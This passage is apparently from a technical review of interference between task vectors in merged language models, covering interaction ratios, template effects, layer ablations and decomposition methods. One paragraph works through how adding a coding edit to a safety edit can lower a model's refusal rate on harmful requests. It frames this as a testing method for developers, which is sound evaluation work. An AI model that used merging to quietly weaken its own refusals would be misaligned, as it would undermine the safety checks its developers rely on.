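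They had predicted that the chat template would also remove the difference, but the difference grew. Both formats present the problem as an instruction, so the difference evidently depends on whether fine-tuning used the template.

Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, traced the drop to the denominator of R. The merged model's output diverged from the base model's about 13 times as much with the training template as without it (0.32 versus 0.025). The interaction did not shrink, and was up to 2.5 times as large with the template. An interaction of 0.002, for example, would be 8% of a divergence of 0.025 but only 0.6% of a divergence of 0.32.

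Two other instruction templates had the same effect, increasing the denominator by a factor of 11 to 35 and lowering R in every case. Ordinary text of similar length before the problem increased both the numerator and the denominator, with no consistent effect on R, and so did the chat template.

Zhu calls this hiding the interference, but whether that description is right depends on how people use the model. For someone who always uses the training template, the interaction is a small part of a large intended change. Someone who sends the problem alone gets much less of the intended change, so the interaction accounts for a larger share of the edits' effect. A low ratio in one format is not evidence of a low ratio in another.

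The measurement for two task vectors also isn't evidence about larger merges. With the training template and full-strength edits, R rose from 0.3% for two task vectors to 20% for four and 82% for six.

### Interference and damage

A high ratio suggests that bad merges fail because of interference. Zhu tested this by removing the interaction from a merged model's features at one layer while the model ran, leaving the features that the edits would produce there if their effects simply added. After removal at an early layer, the later layers restored about 99% of the interaction because their weights still contained the edits. Removal was more effective near the output, where it eliminated 56% of the measured interference between the code and safety edits at layer 25 of 28.

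Removing the interaction did not repair merges that had failed. With six edits at strength 1.5, the 1.5B model's average score on code fell from 0.91 for the single edit to 0.42. Erasing the interaction near the output, at the last token of the prompt, left the score unchanged for all three seeds. When Zhu removed it at every token of both the prompt and the reply, the scores were still only 0.25 to 0.39. In a 7B model with three edits at strength 2, removing the interaction at the last prompt token recovered at most 4% of the lost performance, whereas lowering the strength helped.

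Zhu concludes that the damage comes from the edits' separate effects. That would be the spillover described earlier, where edits add exactly but still harm one another's tasks. The experiment doesn't fully settle this. Near the output, the interaction in the failed 1.5B merge was about twice as long as the features, so removing it was itself a drastic change. Removing only a quarter of it at every token raised the code score for all three seeds, by 0.24, 0.10 and 0.01, although by another measure the model's replies moved further from the single-edit model's.

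R also did not help in choosing a merging method. In the failed 1.5B merge, TIES kept the highest code score (0.84) but had the highest R (93%). A simpler measure, the distance between the merged model's features and those of the single-edit models, ranked the methods much better.

### Testing a safety edit combined with a skill edit

A developer who adds a safety edit to a coding edit will probably test the result in the template used for fine-tuning, which is where R is lowest. Zhu, Li and Cai recommend testing on plain prompts like those users will send, and comparing the pair with a control pair that shares one of the edits. Including chat templates that fine-tuning did not use would also make sense, because the difference between the pairs was largest there.

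These tests don't show whether the model is safe, because Zhu, Li and Cai did not measure how often the merged models complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. The "safety" edit here is a model fine-tuned on safe responses. A developer could apply the same four-model comparison to refusals. Suppose the base model refuses 40% of harmful requests, the model with only the coding edit 35%, the model with only the safety edit 90%, and the model with both 70%. If the edits' effects were additive, the model with both would refuse 35 + 90 − 40 = 85%. Adding the coding edit to the safety edit lowers the refusal rate by 20 points, of which 5 are the coding edit's ordinary side effect and 15 are interference. Lowering the coding edit's strength might reduce both, but the 70% refusal rate matters for safety regardless of what caused the drop.

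R is also only weakly linked to what a model finally writes because it covers only the first token. When the researchers followed reference answers token by token, the pairs differed by 3.7 points on public code problems and by 1.9 points on mathematics problems, where the first token had shown almost no difference. Zhu found that the interaction's divergence fell by a factor of 5 to 35 over 48 tokens of the reply, so it is easiest to see at the first token.

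When Zhu, Li and Cai ran the code that the models wrote, the results were inconclusive. They calculated the four-model difference in the share of programs that passed their tests. On the HumanEval+ benchmark, it was 4.1 points larger for the safety pair, but the 95% interval ran from −2.4 to 12.6. On a second benchmark, MBPP+, the difference was close to zero. They also used only three seeds, and even if all three agree in direction, chance alone would produce that result one time in eight.

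### Do angles between task vectors predict interference?

Predicting interference from the weights alone would take much less compute than running the models. In Zhu's tests on nine held-out pairs, the cosine between two task vectors had a correlation of only 0.25 with their measured interference, although Ilharco and colleagues had suggested that task vectors at right angles interfere less. Summing the size of the feature interaction across layers predicted interference better, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.65, but this requires running all four models.

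Cross-task linearity (CTL) did not distinguish the pairs either. Zhu found cosines of 0.93 to 0.98 for every type of pair. These values support CTL in language models, but they are too uniform to explain why one pair interferes more than another.

Two runs of the same task can interfere strongly even when their task vectors are nearly at right angles. In the 1.5B experiments, the cosine between runs of the same task averaged only 0.018 higher than between runs of different tasks. The 18 task vectors spread over the equivalent of 16.7 independent directions, so most pairs must have been nearly at right angles. Yet two code edits interfered more than any other combination in the comparison. Zhu, Li and Cai suggest doubling as the reason. Since the edits share little of their direction in weight space, the doubling must be mostly in the edits' effects.

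Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) also concluded in *PermDoRA* that angles and orthogonality are weak predictors. They trained separate adapters on subjects such as art and history, then merged two or three of them in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They compared averaging the weight changes directly with averaging only their directions and handling length separately. The two methods performed almost identically.

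This is weak evidence about angles. If the weight changes have equal lengths, the two methods' results point in the same direction, whatever the angles between the adapters. The merged Llama models also answered only about 0.5% of the factual questions correctly, and the Mistral models about 1.2%. These scores are so low that they could show almost no advantage for either method.

Evidence is mixed on whether the cosine between task vectors predicts how well models merge. According to *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Xiong and colleagues increased the cosine while keeping each model's own performance fixed, and the merged model collapsed. Marczak and colleagues found only a weak correlation between cosine and the benefit of merging. Both findings can hold if strongly aligned vectors merge poorly but small differences in cosine among nearly perpendicular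 ones matter little.

### Two mathematics edits that did not add up

Task vectors for similar tasks can also interfere with each other. Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT on number theory and added the task vector to 14 of its 34 layers. Accuracy on number theory rose from 29.6% to 39.4%. They then added a second vector, for counting and probability. At half strength, it reduced the gain in number theory by about a quarter, leaving accuracy near 37%. At full strength, it eliminated the gain, leaving accuracy near 28%, and accuracy on algebra fell from 61.3% to about 50%.

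Lei and colleagues call this destructive interference and attribute it to partly overlapping weight changes. But they don't give the algebra score for the counting vector alone at full strength, so that vector could have caused the damage by itself. When they edited a block of middle layers instead, adding the half-strength counting vector to the other vector slightly improved the result on number theory, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

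### Separating shared from unique components

One proposal for overlapping task vectors, such as the personality vectors, is to split each one into shared and unique components and scale those components differently.

In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) look for output directions that every task vector's matrix can produce at a given layer. For two vectors, they project a direction onto the range of each matrix in turn. The direction keeps its full length if both matrices can produce it and shrinks if only one can. They count a direction as shared if it keeps at least 85% of its length, which allows the two ranges to differ by up to about 23 degrees. The rest of the task vector is its unique component.

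Subtracting only the unique component of a toxicity vector reduced toxicity by 47% on one benchmark while preserving performance on general knowledge. For eight image tasks, average accuracy after merging was 73.6%, compared with 69.0% for ordinary task arithmetic. However, Damirchi and colleagues added the shared component of every pair of tasks as an extra vector with its own trained coefficient. Eight tasks make 28 pairs, so the extra coefficients may explain some of the improvement.

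In *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging* (November 2026), Wang, Zou and Li proposed a version that needs no training data. They express all the task vectors at a layer in one set of directions and measure how strongly each vector acts along each direction. A direction is common if the strengths are similar across tasks, and unique if one or a few tasks dominate. They merge the common parts with an existing method, then add the unique parts with a separate coefficient β between 0 and 1.

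This improved 42 of 44 combinations of base model and merging method. The table gives results for ordinary task arithmetic, where 100 is the performance of the separate fine-tuned models:

| Base model | Ordinary merge | With separation |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (images) | 71.8 | 85.0 |
| RoBERTa-Large (text classification) | 58.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama, 3B | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| Llama, 8B | 93.7 | 94.1 |
| Gemma, 9B | 92.0 | 94.8 |

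The gains are large for image and text classifiers but small for most generative language models. The split also ignores signs, so if two edits act equally strongly along a direction but change the output in opposite ways, that direction still counts as common even though the edits cancel.

The improvement may not come from less interference. With ordinary task arithmetic at strength λ, the merged change is the sum of λC + βR over all tasks, where C and R are a vector's common and unique parts. The method therefore rescales parts of each vector and then adds them as usual. Calculating the interaction ratio for these rescaled vectors, at equal overall length, would show whether they interact less or whether each part just has a better strength.
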